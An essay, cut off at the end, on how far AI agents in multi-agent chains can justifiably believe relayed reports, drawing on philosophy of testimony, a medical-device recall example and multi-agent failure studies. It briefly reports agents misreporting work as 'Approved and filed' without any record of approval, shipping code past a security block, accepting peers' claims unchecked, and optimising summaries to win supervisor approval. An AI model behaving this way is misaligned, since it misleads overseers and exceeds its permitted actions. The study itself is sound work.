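# How much to believe a report passed along a chain of AI systems

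## When one AI system reports what another told it

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by using tools. It might run a search, read the results, choose the next step and repeat. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a June 2025 definition from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Developers now often run several agents on one job, and the agents send each other messages in ordinary language. An agent in such a system regularly acts on facts it got from another agent and has not looked up itself, and that other agent may have been repeating a third.

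People get much of their knowledge from what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony, which Robin Hill, in Communications of the ACM, defines as any act of telling from one person to another, in speech or in writing. What a witness says in court is a special case. When AI systems pass a report along a chain, we need to ask what justifies the last system in believing it and how far that system's confidence should fall with each retelling.

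### Where chains come from

Many chains come from delegation, in which a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, splits a job into parts and gives each to a subagent. In the Anthropic research tool that Willison describes, a lead agent plans the work and creates subagents that search in parallel and condense their findings for the lead. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a framework for personal agents, explains that delegation keeps the orchestrator's context short, because each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only its result, without the reasoning behind it. This also hides how the subagent got its answer, which a careful listener would most want to know. Subagents can have subagents of their own. In Anthropic's coding agent, nesting goes three layers deep, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

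Chains also form when models summarize one another. When a job is too long for one context window, an agent works for a while and writes a summary, and the next agent starts from that. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measures the resulting loss as a "handoff tax", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the next agent's probability of success from the full workspace to its probability of success from the summary alone. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time from the workspace and 81% from the summary, the tax is ln(0.90/0.81), about 0.105. The full definition also corrects for the burden that a long workspace places on the model. The tax measures lost success at a task, not false belief. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of false belief, in which the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without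 checking that the earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

In the third arrangement, the agents never exchange messages. One leaves a note and another reads it later. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which agents write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A scouting agent writes a memo listing useful results from a library of existing proofs, and a proof-writing agent works from the memo instead of searching again. Mistakes in the memo do little harm, because the proof checker will reject any step that relies on a result that doesn't exist. Most notes aren't checked this way, and the session that wrote a note may have ended long before anyone has a question about it.

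### The recall of batch 417

Suppose a purchasing agent is about to order a medical device from batch 417, and the manufacturer has published a recall notice. A search agent reads the notice and writes a report, which a summarizing agent condenses. A coordinating agent passes the summary to the purchasing agent, which must decide from this one short message whether batch 417 is under recall.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
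|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI system that carries out tasks and exchanges messages with other systems | Any of the four systems |
| Source | The document, measurement or observer from which a report starts | The recall notice |
| Relay | One step in which an agent receives a report and passes on its own version | For instance, the summarizing agent's step |
| Chain | The ordered series of relays between the source and the final recipient | Three relays: search, summary, coordination |
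| Recipient | The agent or person who must decide whether to believe the report that arrives | The purchasing agent |
| Prior | The probability a recipient gives to a claim before the report arrives | 10% that batch 417 is under recall |
| Defeater | A reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief | Evidence that the summarizing agent read the wrong notice |

Each relay has a 5% chance of reversing the answer, whether it is "recalled" or "not recalled". This figure and the prior are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Real relays also make errors other than reversals, such as dropping the batch number or changing "may be affected" to "is affected".

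A defeater can be evidence against a claim, or it can only remove the reason for believing it. If the purchasing agent finds a later notice that withdraws the recall, it has a reason to think the claim false. If it finds that the summarizing agent was working from a notice about some other device, it has lost its reason for believing the report but learned nothing about batch 417, so its confidence should go back to roughly the 10% it started from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two rival principles for believing a speaker, and under both, an unanswered defeater takes the justification away.

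### Whether a model's output is testimony

Philosophers developed the theory of testimony for human speakers, and it is disputed whether any of it applies to machines. Some define testifying as asserting. C. A. J. Coady's influential account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is stricter. The statement must be evidence that the speaker offers as evidence, the speaker must have the competence or authority to make it truly, and it must be directed to people who need evidence on an unsettled question. Critics of AI testimony think language models don't meet even the simpler definition, because they do not assert anything.

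One argument for this is that assertion is intentional speech, which requires a prior intention, so a model's output isn't assertion if the model has no beliefs or intentions in the full sense. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) presents this argument but questions how much it settles. Even if the output is only "quasi-assertion", it doesn't follow that it is a worse way of passing on knowledge. The paper gives the example of an airport loudspeaker. An employee's announcement of a gate change is an assertion, so why would the same words over the same loudspeaker not be one when a computer produces them? A defender of the argument can answer that the computer's words get their standing only from the airport. That seems right to me for loudspeakers, but it shifts the dispute from intention to who is responsible for the words.

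Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines make no assertions, and that their outputs give no reason for belief until a human being vouches for them. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. They argue that only a being that others can hold responsible can make this commitment, and that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" in front of red things. Someone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, much as they could from a photocell, but the parrot has made no claim.

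The parrot also shows the limit of the argument. A reliable squawk is evidence, and Sparrow and Flenady allow a person who has watched a machine's outputs track some phenomenon to form beliefs on that basis. They insist only that the responsibility for doing so is the person's. Their conclusion therefore bears mainly on who owes a justification, and much less on how probable it is that batch 417 is under recall. (It also rests on the premise that machines cannot be responsible, which they present as a near consensus; they call their own argument for it controversial.)

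Chains do make their worry more serious, though. The purchasing agent is also a machine, so on this account it can't vouch for what it hears. The message could pass through all four agents without anyone having claimed that batch 417 is under recall, and if the agents belong to different companies, it may be unclear which person is responsible for the message.

Jennifer Lackey's distinction between speaker testimony and hearer testimony is the most useful idea on the other side. Speaker testimony requires that the speaker reasonably intend to convey some information, while hearer testimony requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying it, partly because of what the communication means. The purchasing agent's reliance on the summary fits hearer testimony well. A critic could still object that a model performs no "act of communication", but performing one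 is a much weaker requirement than having beliefs or moral responsibility.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at practice. It borrows a distinction from Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig between a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, and an informant. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated. With an informant, they also ask whether it is sincere and well placed to know, and they challenge it and accept its corrections. People treat AI systems as informants. For example, the purchasing agent can ask the summarizing agent which notice it relied on, though the reply may be inaccurate.

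Other positions lie between these. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, recommends modelling an AI as if it were a human testifier where that helps. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the word "testimony" and finds "quasi-testimony" unnecessary. In a conference abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), Ted Mark treats a model's output as an indirect report of what some speaker would say. If Mark is right, a model answering from its training is already retelling something, even before a second agent is involved. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than it preserves who said a thing or what would count against it.

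For chains, testimony is best understood from the hearer's side, as a statement that a recipient may come to believe because someone or something said it. The narrower dispute over whether AI output is testimony still matters in a few ways. Anti-reductionists let a hearer believe testimony without positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, but this applies to AI agents only if their output is testimony in the relevant sense. Reductionists require that evidence either way. The assurance view grounds a hearer's justification in the speaker's taking responsibility for the claim, so a report that nobody takes responsibility for has no assurance to pass on.

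Many other questions don't depend on whether an AI system asserts what it reports or merely produces the words. A relay that reverses one answer in twenty does so either way, and the probability calculation needs only the error rate. The distinction also doesn't affect how much weight two agreeing chains deserve or whether opening the notice is worth the effort. Even deception is mostly a question of what messages an agent sends and under what conditions, and a recipient can guard against false messages without deciding whether the agent "lies" in the full sense.

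### Believing an agent and letting it act

Trust in what an agent reports is a matter of degree and depends on evidence, while permission is a rule about what the agent may do, set by whoever has authority over the system. Software records permissions without reference to trust, and a read-only agent may well be the most accurate reporter in the system. For example, in the orchestration rules of *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, subagents inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them, and the orchestrator must not give writing tasks to read-only subagents.

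So the purchasing agent might be nearly certain that batch 417 is under recall but have no authority to cancel the order, or have the authority but very poor grounds for using it. Confidence and authority get confused in messages about approval. "The manager has approved a replacement" is a factual claim, and believing it, to whatever degree, does not create the approval. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents acting for different people and organizations. In one contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no approval record in the designated place. The reverse happened in a software release, where a security agent correctly flagged a malicious package with a "BLOCK" and the release agent shipped the code anyway.

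An approval is also weak evidence that a report is true. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) distinguishes summaries meant only to secure approval from those that improve the supervisor's understanding of what was done and why. An agent can get good at securing approval by learning what its supervisor tends to accept, and a chain of such agents could get approval at every step without anyone having looked at the notice.

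### How often failures start in a handoff

The most widely cited figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. In the October 2025 version, which covers 1,642 recorded runs, misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of failures. That is too high as an estimate for handoffs, because about 13 percentage points are cases where an agent's action did not match its own stated reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Removing those cases leaves about 19%. This is still a rough estimate, because an agent can drift off its task without any faulty message, and some failures counted under verification involve accepting a faulty message.

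Other papers report the number differently. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives 36.94%, from an earlier and much smaller sample. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that roughly one in three failures was miscoordination between agents, apparently based on the same research and including the reasoning-action mismatches. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes more practical use of the three headings, as places to put a check: the instructions each agent gets, the handoffs, and the criteria for calling the job finished.

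Newer work gives no comparable rate but describes a more worrying pattern. Shekkizhar and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using 2026 models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no case in which an agent went back to a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes reran computations. In one run, the lead agent accepted website text quoted by a peer and filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. The tagging was largely automatic, with human checks on the most important tags, so it may have missed an exception, but such errors are unlikely to explain the pattern.

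*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates, in which agents answer the same question and then see each other's answers, so its results apply only partly to relays. The paper compares 3,211 failed debates, mostly among smaller open models, with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. A wrong framing that persisted through the discussion appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

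## Deciding whether to trust a single agent by default

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the agents had a right to believe what they were told. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about when a hearer has that right. Even a single relay shows the disagreement. Suppose the search agent opens the recall notice and reports straight to the purchasing agent that batch 417 is under recall. The purchasing agent hasn't seen the notice, has never dealt with the search agent, and sees nothing wrong with the message. Should it believe the report?

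### Two principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two main answers as principles. Reductionists accept Positive Reasons, which says that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions hold. The hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered sign that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. The view is called reductionism because it reduces learning from testimony to more basic abilities. On this view, the purchasing agent would perceive the message, remember how similar messages turned out, and infer that this one is probably true as well.

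Anti-reductionists accept Presumptive Right, which drops the condition about positive reasons. On this view, the purchasing agent is justified in believing the report if it has no undefeated defeater, even without evidence in the search agent's favour. Some add that the hearer must be alert enough to notice a defeater if there were one.

The word "undefeated" matters in both principles because a later discovery can remove a reason for doubt. For example, a log may show that the search agent opened the wrong notice and then, on the next line, that it opened the right one.

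The principles are therefore consistent when the recipient has observed an agent's good record or knows the agent has a fault. They conflict only when the recipient has no evidence either way, which is common when agents from different companies first meet.

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses a weaker default, on which a speaker's word gives the hearer only some reason to believe it. The entry's objection is that people don't behave this way, since someone who asks a stranger for directions usually just believes the answer. This objection has less force for software, because an agent can assign a claim a probability, such as 60% or 90%, and decide how far a stranger's report should change it from a starting value of, say, 10%.

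### What Hume and Reid relied on

Reductionism goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, he traced our confidence in witnesses entirely to experience, in which we have found that people mostly tell the truth and that their reports usually match the facts. Hume thought we would place no confidence in testimony if experience had not shown us that people have fairly good memories, lean towards the truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. He argued that the strength of our trust should follow the record. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Trust should also drop when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

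By Hume's standard, the purchasing agent needs a record of the search agent's earlier reports, compared with the notices they described. The search agent presumably feels no shame, but a good record would still justify believing it, because Hume bases belief on the match between reports and facts and treats shame as one of the things experience reveals about people. The lack of shame does remove a reason to expect the record to continue. A person who dreads exposure today will probably dread it next month, whereas a developer can change the model behind the search agent at any time.

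Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, started from human nature. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes his view that God, who meant us to be social, gave us "a propensity to speak the truth" and a matching "disposition to confide in the veracity of others". Modern versions can replace God with nature, and they add some sense of when not to trust a speaker. They also compare testimony to perception. We believe our eyes without independent proof that they work, and anti-reductionists think that whatever entitles us to do this also entitles us to believe speakers. On this view, the purchasing agent would not need to collect a track record, only to stay alert for signs of trouble, such as a report that names the wrong device.

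Reid's argument needs the disposition to believe and the disposition to tell the truth to come as a pair, but in AI agents they have different origins. Developers build agents to act on what tools and other agents return, which produces something like the disposition to believe. Making agents truthful takes separate work. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the honesty of current models as still somewhat limited and brittle. It also describes their pursuit of accuracy as largely instrumental. For example, a model may check that a citation exists because this helps it meet the criteria that earn reward. A system could easily end up with agents that readily believe unreliable reports from one another.

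A follower of Reid can reply that people also tell the truth partly because it benefits them, and that the origin of a disposition doesn't matter if the speaker has it. Both points are fair, but the argument then covers only the models that have the disposition, and people find out which ones do by testing them. A strict anti-reductionist would add that the purchasing agent need not have done the testing, or even know about it. That view is consistent, but it means the purchasing agent can't tell, from its own position, whether it is dealing with the kind of speaker Reid had in mind.

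### Evidence about this agent, on this subject

Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons must support. Global reductionists think a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. For the purchasing agent, this would be evidence that AI agents' reports are mostly true. One objection is that testimony is too varied for such evidence to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that your friends are probably excellent authorities on which music they like and much worse ones on politics. Similarly, an agent may copy batch numbers from pages almost without error but be quite unreliable about why it picked those pages.

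Local reductionists require evidence about this speaker on this occasion. The purchasing agent would need to know, for example, how often this search agent has been right about recall notices. Evidence that it summarizes news well would help little.

Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known defender of this position, lets a hearer assume by default that a speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is competent. The purchasing agent could assume that the search agent is not trying to mislead it, but would need evidence that the search agent can read a notice correctly. Assuming sincerity is less safe here than it was for asking directions, because agents do sometimes deceive deliberately. Fricker also holds that a hearer should always monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, and she called the opposing rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

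The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers Fricker with a dilemma. If monitoring means only that the hearer would notice warning signs if there were any, then her view hardly differs from a cautious anti-reductionism. If it means making a special effort each time to check the speaker's honesty and competence, people can't do that in ordinary conversation.

A program can easily compare every incoming message with a list of warning signs, which would take a person too much effort. Whether a person would have noticed a warning sign is also usually a guess, but an operator can test the purchasing agent by replaying the same message with "batch 471" in one place and "batch 417" in another, or with a link to some other device's notice.

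Local reductionism faces three further objections. A traveller who has just arrived in a new country seems justified in believing a passer-by who says the hotel is three blocks away, despite knowing almost nothing about that person. Small children learn from their parents without evidence that their parents are reliable. And some psychological research suggests that people are poor at spotting false statements, so if we needed that skill to be justified in believing others, we would rarely be justified.

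Defenders reply that the traveller knows from context that the question was easy and that the passer-by had no reason to lie. The purchasing agent may have similar evidence even about a stranger, for example that the report came through the company's own channel and that reading a batch number off a notice is easy. The children are a more instructive comparison, because a newly started agent has no experience of its colleagues. Unless it keeps a memory between sessions, it stays in that position however long it works. It can start with evidence that somebody else collected, but then it has to take that person's word for it. Whether language models can learn from a record to spot unreliable speakers is an open empirical question.

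### Coady's and Burge's case for a presumption

C. A. J. Coady thinks reductionists misdescribe what hearers do. When he rings the telephone company about a lost bill and an anonymous voice tells him that he owes $165, he just believes it, without inferring it from premises about the speaker's honesty. Stephen Schiffer replies that this confuses the steps in someone's thinking with the beliefs that support the conclusion. A purchasing agent that never mentions the search agent's reliability in its written reasoning could likewise be relying on evidence of that reliability, for instance through a setting that its operator derived from tests.

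Coady's deeper argument is that a community can't have a language at all unless there is some connection between its testimony and the truth. He imagines Martians whose apparent reports never match what is in front of them, and asks what reason we would have to think they were reporting anything. If a community's statements were generally unconnected with the facts, nobody could work out what the statements meant. Coady concludes that Hume was wrong to treat the connection as something we happened to discover.

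At most, this argument guarantees the truth of the many obvious beliefs that all speakers share, such as that there is an earth or that 2 + 2 = 4. People rarely state these. They testify to what the hearer doesn't already know, and such statements are more likely to be wrong. If Coady is right, the search agent must mean roughly what we mean by "recall" and "batch", but it can still be wrong about batch 417.

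Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person may accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. Burge calls this an entitlement, and a hearer can have it without being able to cite any evidence. He argues that an intelligible statement presupposes rational abilities, so on the face of it the statement comes from a rational source. Since reason is a guide to truth, the presumption favours believing it.

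Language models weaken the inference from a message's being intelligible to its coming from reason. Marchal and colleagues note that these models can produce coherent, authoritative text while stating falsehoods. Burge observes that lying for the fun of it would be a form of craziness. That is a good reason to presume that people are sincere, but not to presume that a batch number reported by a model is real, since a model can invent one without any motive.

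Burge can be defended here, because his argument allows the rational source to be further back than the speaker. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models reliably transmit information that people have already established by reasoning, although the models don't grasp the reasons. That fits the search agent when it copies correctly from the notice. But when it makes something up, the claim has no rational source, and the sentence the purchasing agent sees is just as intelligible.

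Burge's entitlement is slight, and by his own account it needs supporting evidence to withstand the usual doubts. In an example from the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone with a New York accent once gave you bad directions, and you now meet a stranger with the same accent. Unless you can show that the accent is irrelevant, you lose your entitlement to believe the stranger. Similarly, a single earlier mistake by an agent running the same model could remove the purchasing agent's entitlement until it had evidence that the mistake was a fluke. In a busy system such a mistake will happen early, and from then on an anti-reductionist of Burge's kind needs much the same evidence as a reductionist.

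### Whether a presumption makes agents gullible

Reductionists mainly object that Presumptive Right lets people believe things they plainly shouldn't. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees a group of aliens drop a notebook containing what seems to be an account, in English, of hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence for or against the story, knows nothing about how these aliens use such notebooks, and would be foolish to believe it.

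An unfamiliar AI agent warrants more default trust than the alien notebook but less than the passer-by in a foreign city. The purchasing agent has general evidence about language models, which nobody has about the aliens, but it can't assume that this search agent cares about being helpful, as most people on a street do.

Anti-reductionists usually answer that a hearer's background knowledge filters out absurd reports. A report of snow on Miami Beach is so implausible that the hearer has a special reason to object, which counts as a defeater. The filter works well against wild claims but does very little against ordinary mistakes. If batch 417 is under recall, the false report "Batch 417 is not under recall" will still seem more plausible to the purchasing agent than the truth, because the agent gave a recall only a 10% chance to begin with.

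The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers another defence of default trust. It argues that human testimony on everyday matters is overwhelmingly true, and that people who say falsehoods are common are mostly remembering the few that stood out. It attributes this reliability to the background conditions of ordinary conversation, including shared values and the loss of trust that follows when someone is caught saying something false. But an agent that misreports a notice loses nothing unless somebody keeps a record and acts on it. People may also underestimate how often agents report falsehoods. They notice human errors because they act on what they hear and see it go wrong, whereas an agent's false report can end up in a finished order without anyone noticing.

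### Agents that vouch for one another

Reductionism has its own problem, because the positive reasons it requires may themselves depend on testimony. To check that Alice usually speaks the truth, you may have to rely on Bill. To check Bill you need Carly, and to check Carly you need Alice again or a fourth person, so the reasons run in a circle or never end. Coady raised this against global reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that local reductionists avoid it because you can check a report yourself, for example by going to your friend's house to see the new puppy.

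An agent may have no way to check another agent's reliability directly. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the coordinating agent whether the search agent is reliable. The coordinating agent says yes because the summarizing agent has never complained. But the summarizing agent has never complained because it has only seen the search agent's reports, and nobody has compared those reports with the original notices.

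One reply is that this circularity is everywhere. We can check how reliable our senses are only by using them, so if the objection defeated testimony, it would also defeat perception. This may be a good answer to a sceptic, but it gives the purchasing agent no way to tell a circle of reliable agents from one whose agents all make the same mistake.

Another reply relies on inference to the best explanation instead of a track record. If a stranger tells you which train goes to New York University, the best explanation is usually that the stranger knows and wants to help. Likewise, the best explanation of the search agent's report may be that the notice lists batch 417. But a language model's report can have rival explanations that would seem odd for a person. For example, the model may have filled in a batch number because reports of this type normally contain one. Even the best explanation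 is often only good enough to be worth testing.

The most useful reply to the circularity problem is that when a search agent relays a document, its report can be checked against the original, which is usually still available. An operator can open fifty recall notices and compare each with what the search agent said about it. A notice is itself testimony from the manufacturer, but the operator doesn't need to trust the manufacturer to see whether the two texts agree. Agreement gives the operator a reason to rely on the search agent without taking anyone's word for it, though it doesn't show that the notices are correct.

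A developer's tests can do the same job for the people who ran them, since they saw the results. For everybody else, a published score is one more report. The score does rest on somebody's observation of the results, but so does almost any true report. If that were enough to satisfy reductionism, reductionism would rule out very little.

The purchasing agent could test the search agent by sending it some notices whose contents the purchasing agent already knows. Or the purchasing agent's operator could run the test and build the result into the system as a trust setting. The purchasing agent would then have only the operator's word, and a strict reductionist would deny that it has reasons of its own. That may not matter much in practice. If Sparrow and Flenady are right that responsibility for relying on a machine always lies with a person, the operator is the one who needs reasons and already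 has them from the test.

An agent's test score can be genuine and still be poor evidence that its reports are accurate. Marchal and colleagues observe that most current tests of factual accuracy are narrow question-and-answer sets drawn from fixed collections of text, while agents work with information that changes. A model that does well on medical exam questions might still report a recall as active when the manufacturer withdrew it yesterday.

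### Conditions on both the speaker and the hearer

Lackey's own view draws on both sides. The hearer needs some positive reasons that don't rest on testimony, but only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The speaker must also actually be reliable. A few successful comparisons and the knowledge that the question is simple would be enough for the purchasing agent. The search agent would have to read notices accurately, whether or not the purchasing agent could prove it.

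This hybrid view handles the hard cases fairly well. The finder of the alien notebook has no positive reasons, so belief is unjustified. The traveller in a foreign city has weak reasons, which are enough if the passer-by does know the way. However, the purchasing agent could do everything right and still hold an unjustified belief, because the search agent was less reliable than it appeared. Critics also say that some hybrid views inherit the old objections or introduce new ones. The view is still useful to people designing a system, because different people can work on its two conditions. A developer works on making the speaker reliable, and an operator makes sure the recipient has some evidence of that reliability.

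Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose grounds for trusting AI agents that mostly concern the speaker. They want agents to be demonstrably competent, with minimum standards agreed for each field before wide deployment. They want an agent's claims to be open to refutation, so on request it should give its evidence, the weight it gave to conflicting sources and the conditions under which its conclusion would fail. They also want agents to behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would, which they define by conduct, leaving aside whether the agent has inner states.

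They also want tests of how well agents judge the trustworthiness of other agents. This is sensible, and the usual tests of citations and source-matching leave that skill out.

The proposal is an untested programme for future systems, and parts of it depend on abilities that models don't yet reliably have. A model's written reasoning may be a plausible story produced after the answer, so the search agent's explanation could also be false. The paper also cites research in which people gained misplaced confidence merely because they were given an explanation. It suggests that when two trustworthy agents disagree, a third "verifier" agent could examine their logs and decide. The problem with Alice, Bill and Carly then applies to the verifier too, unless somebody has tested it against cases with known answers.

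The paper also recommends signed credentials that identify an agent's developer and model version. The purchasing agent can use them to check whether the search agent is still running the version that somebody tested, which matters a good deal if its trust is based on the search agent's record. A signature can't establish that a report is accurate.

### One falsehood under three levels of trust

Trusting a speaker by default can do harm when the speaker is wrong, as an experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) shows. The experiment simulates a mining settlement called Copperhollow, where five workers draw water, dig ore and haul it. The workers are ordinary deterministic programs with a store of beliefs, and no language model takes part in their decisions. A central ledger checks every attempted action against the true state of the world and blocks impossible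 ones. An outside "oracle" can tell the workers things, and each worker has a number for how far it trusts the oracle.

The researchers wrote one false claim about the production of a lot that had never existed and delivered it to all five workers at the same time. They did this in three runs of one simulated week under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Trust in the oracle | What became of the claim | Futile actions in each run |
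|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | +0.6 | Stored with a weight of 0.6 | 961, 837, 877 |
| Ungated | Check bypassed | Stored with a weight of 0.8 | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusting | −0.5 | Rejected at every delivery | 0, 0, 0 |

The workers that believed the claim kept trying to act on the lot, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. So the false claim never entered the official record, but it wasted the workers' time all week. Only the trust setting differed between the conditions, so the cause is unusually clear.

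It made no real difference whether the workers held the claim at a confidence of 0.6 or 0.8, because the rules that chose their actions checked only whether a belief was present and ignored its confidence level and source. Giving an agent graded confidence can protect it only if its decisions use the grades.

The figure of roughly nine hundred actions is probably specific to these programs, which could not learn from a refusal. In another part of the study, Marsden and colleagues replaced the workers with a panel run by a language model. When someone else had reserved a resource, the panel tried one to three times per run and then stopped, while the original programs tried about 41 times. The researchers don't know whether the model stopped because it had read the refusals. Still, a purchasing agent running on a modern model might well have given up on the missing lot by the end of the first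 morning.

A more serious limit is that the only claim to reach the workers was the false one, so the zeros in the last row of the table don't account for the harm of rejecting true reports. In the quiet runs, which had no planted falsehood, trusting and distrusting workers consulted the oracle 266 times. It declined 262 times and gave a malformed reply the other four. The experimenters also assigned the trust levels themselves, so the study doesn't show how an agent could come to set them correctly.

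In a different set of runs in the same settlement, saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and a tribunal had to decide what caused each collapse. The tribunal could consult the inhabitants' beliefs in only some runs. When there were no witnesses and no readable tool marks, the tribunal that used these beliefs blamed the wrong cause or person in 60 of 102 cases. The tribunal without them left all 102 cases unresolved, which was right because it had no evidence.

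The researchers then added one truthful eyewitness. With or without readable marks, access to the inhabitants' beliefs let the tribunal name the real saboteur in 16 more cases out of 107, with no false names. A tribunal that refused to consult them missed all 16. This is the best possible case for listening, because the eyewitness was truthful by design. Taken together, though, the runs suggest that no fixed level of trust in a channel is right without some knowledge of what it usually carries.

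### When the messages run to thousands

Suppose the purchasing agent receives 10,000 reports from the search agent, and 5% of them are wrong. If the purchasing agent believes every report that raises no alarm, it could end up with up to 500 false beliefs. If it required evidence about the speaker and had none, it would avoid those 500 but miss 9,500 true ones. Presumptive Right is correct that when most reports are true, a recipient that waits for proof loses far more true beliefs than it avoids false ones, and that trusting by default lets new agents start work at once. But it gives the recipient no way to find out that the error rate is 5%. The mistakes are plausible, so few of them raise an alarm, and the recipient accepts the last report as readily as the first.

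A reductionist can do better by sampling. If an agent makes mistakes in 5% of its reports, comparing 60 randomly chosen reports with their notices gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If an operator compares 300 and finds them all correct, the error rate is very probably below 1%. Those 300 reports are only 3% of the traffic, so the old objection that hearers can't feasibly check their speakers mostly fails here, at least for a busy agent that does one kind of work and leaves its sources on file.

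Checking becomes laborious again when there are many agents and subjects, because the local reductionist is right that an agent's record on one subject is poor evidence about its reliability on another. At 300 comparisons per agent per subject, twenty agents reporting on five subjects each would need 30,000. Lackey's hybrid would let the purchasing agent trust them after far fewer comparisons, though some of the twenty might not deserve that trust. Each time a developer replaces the model behind an agent, somebody also has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

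## Deciding what a relayed report inherits from its source

The purchasing agent can use a record of accurate reports to judge how far to trust an agent that read the notice itself. But in the recall chain, the purchasing agent hears only from the coordinating agent, two steps removed from the agent that opened the notice. Some philosophers think knowledge itself passes down such a chain, while others think the recipient gets only some words and whatever reasons there are for thinking them reliable. The two views have very different implications for how a report degrades.

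### Knowledge handed from speaker to hearer

The transmission view consists of two claims. The first is that a hearer comes to know something if the speaker knows it and the hearer believes it on the basis of the speaker's testimony, with no undefeated defeater (an unanswered reason to doubt it). The second is that a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, Graham and Bachman (2019) compare this to a friend paying your bar tab, which the friend can do if they have money but not if they are as broke as you are.

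Much of the view's appeal comes from an analogy with memory. People can't know by memory today what they never knew before, and on this view, hearers likewise can't get knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. The analogy is unusually close for AI agents, since an agent that resumes work from its own notes remembers by reading a message.

Taken literally, the second half poses a serious problem for chains of AI agents. On the usual account, knowing something requires believing it, so if language models have no beliefs, the coordinating agent has no knowledge to pass on, even when every word of its message is right. Many defenders of transmission hold a weaker version, though they adopted it for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates it as the claim that the hearer knows only if the first speaker in the chain knows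 in some way that doesn't rest on testimony. The report about Batch 417 meets that condition because the first speaker is the person at the manufacturer who issued the recall, and the agents in between don't need to know or believe anything.

The inheritance view is the parallel claim that whatever evidence justifies the speaker's belief also justifies the hearer's. If a friend at a taco truck tells you that it is busy, your friend's sight of the queue justifies your belief, even though you have never seen the queue yourself. Likewise, the text of the notice would justify the purchasing agent's belief, even though the agent's context window holds only a short summary.

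The idea that a listener inherits the speaker's evidence is attractive for long chains, because the evidence doesn't weaken with distance. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an awkward case. Two detectives each tell you that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. Neither mentions a name. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief. Yet if you had inherited both sets of evidence, they would conflict and would not support that conclusion.

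The purchasing agent would be in the same position if two search agents each reported that exactly one batch was under recall, but one had read "417" and the other "471". Both reports would support the claim, even though the different batch numbers show that something had gone wrong. The purchasing agent can't see this discrepancy if the chain passes on only conclusions.

### A middle agent that doesn't believe its own message

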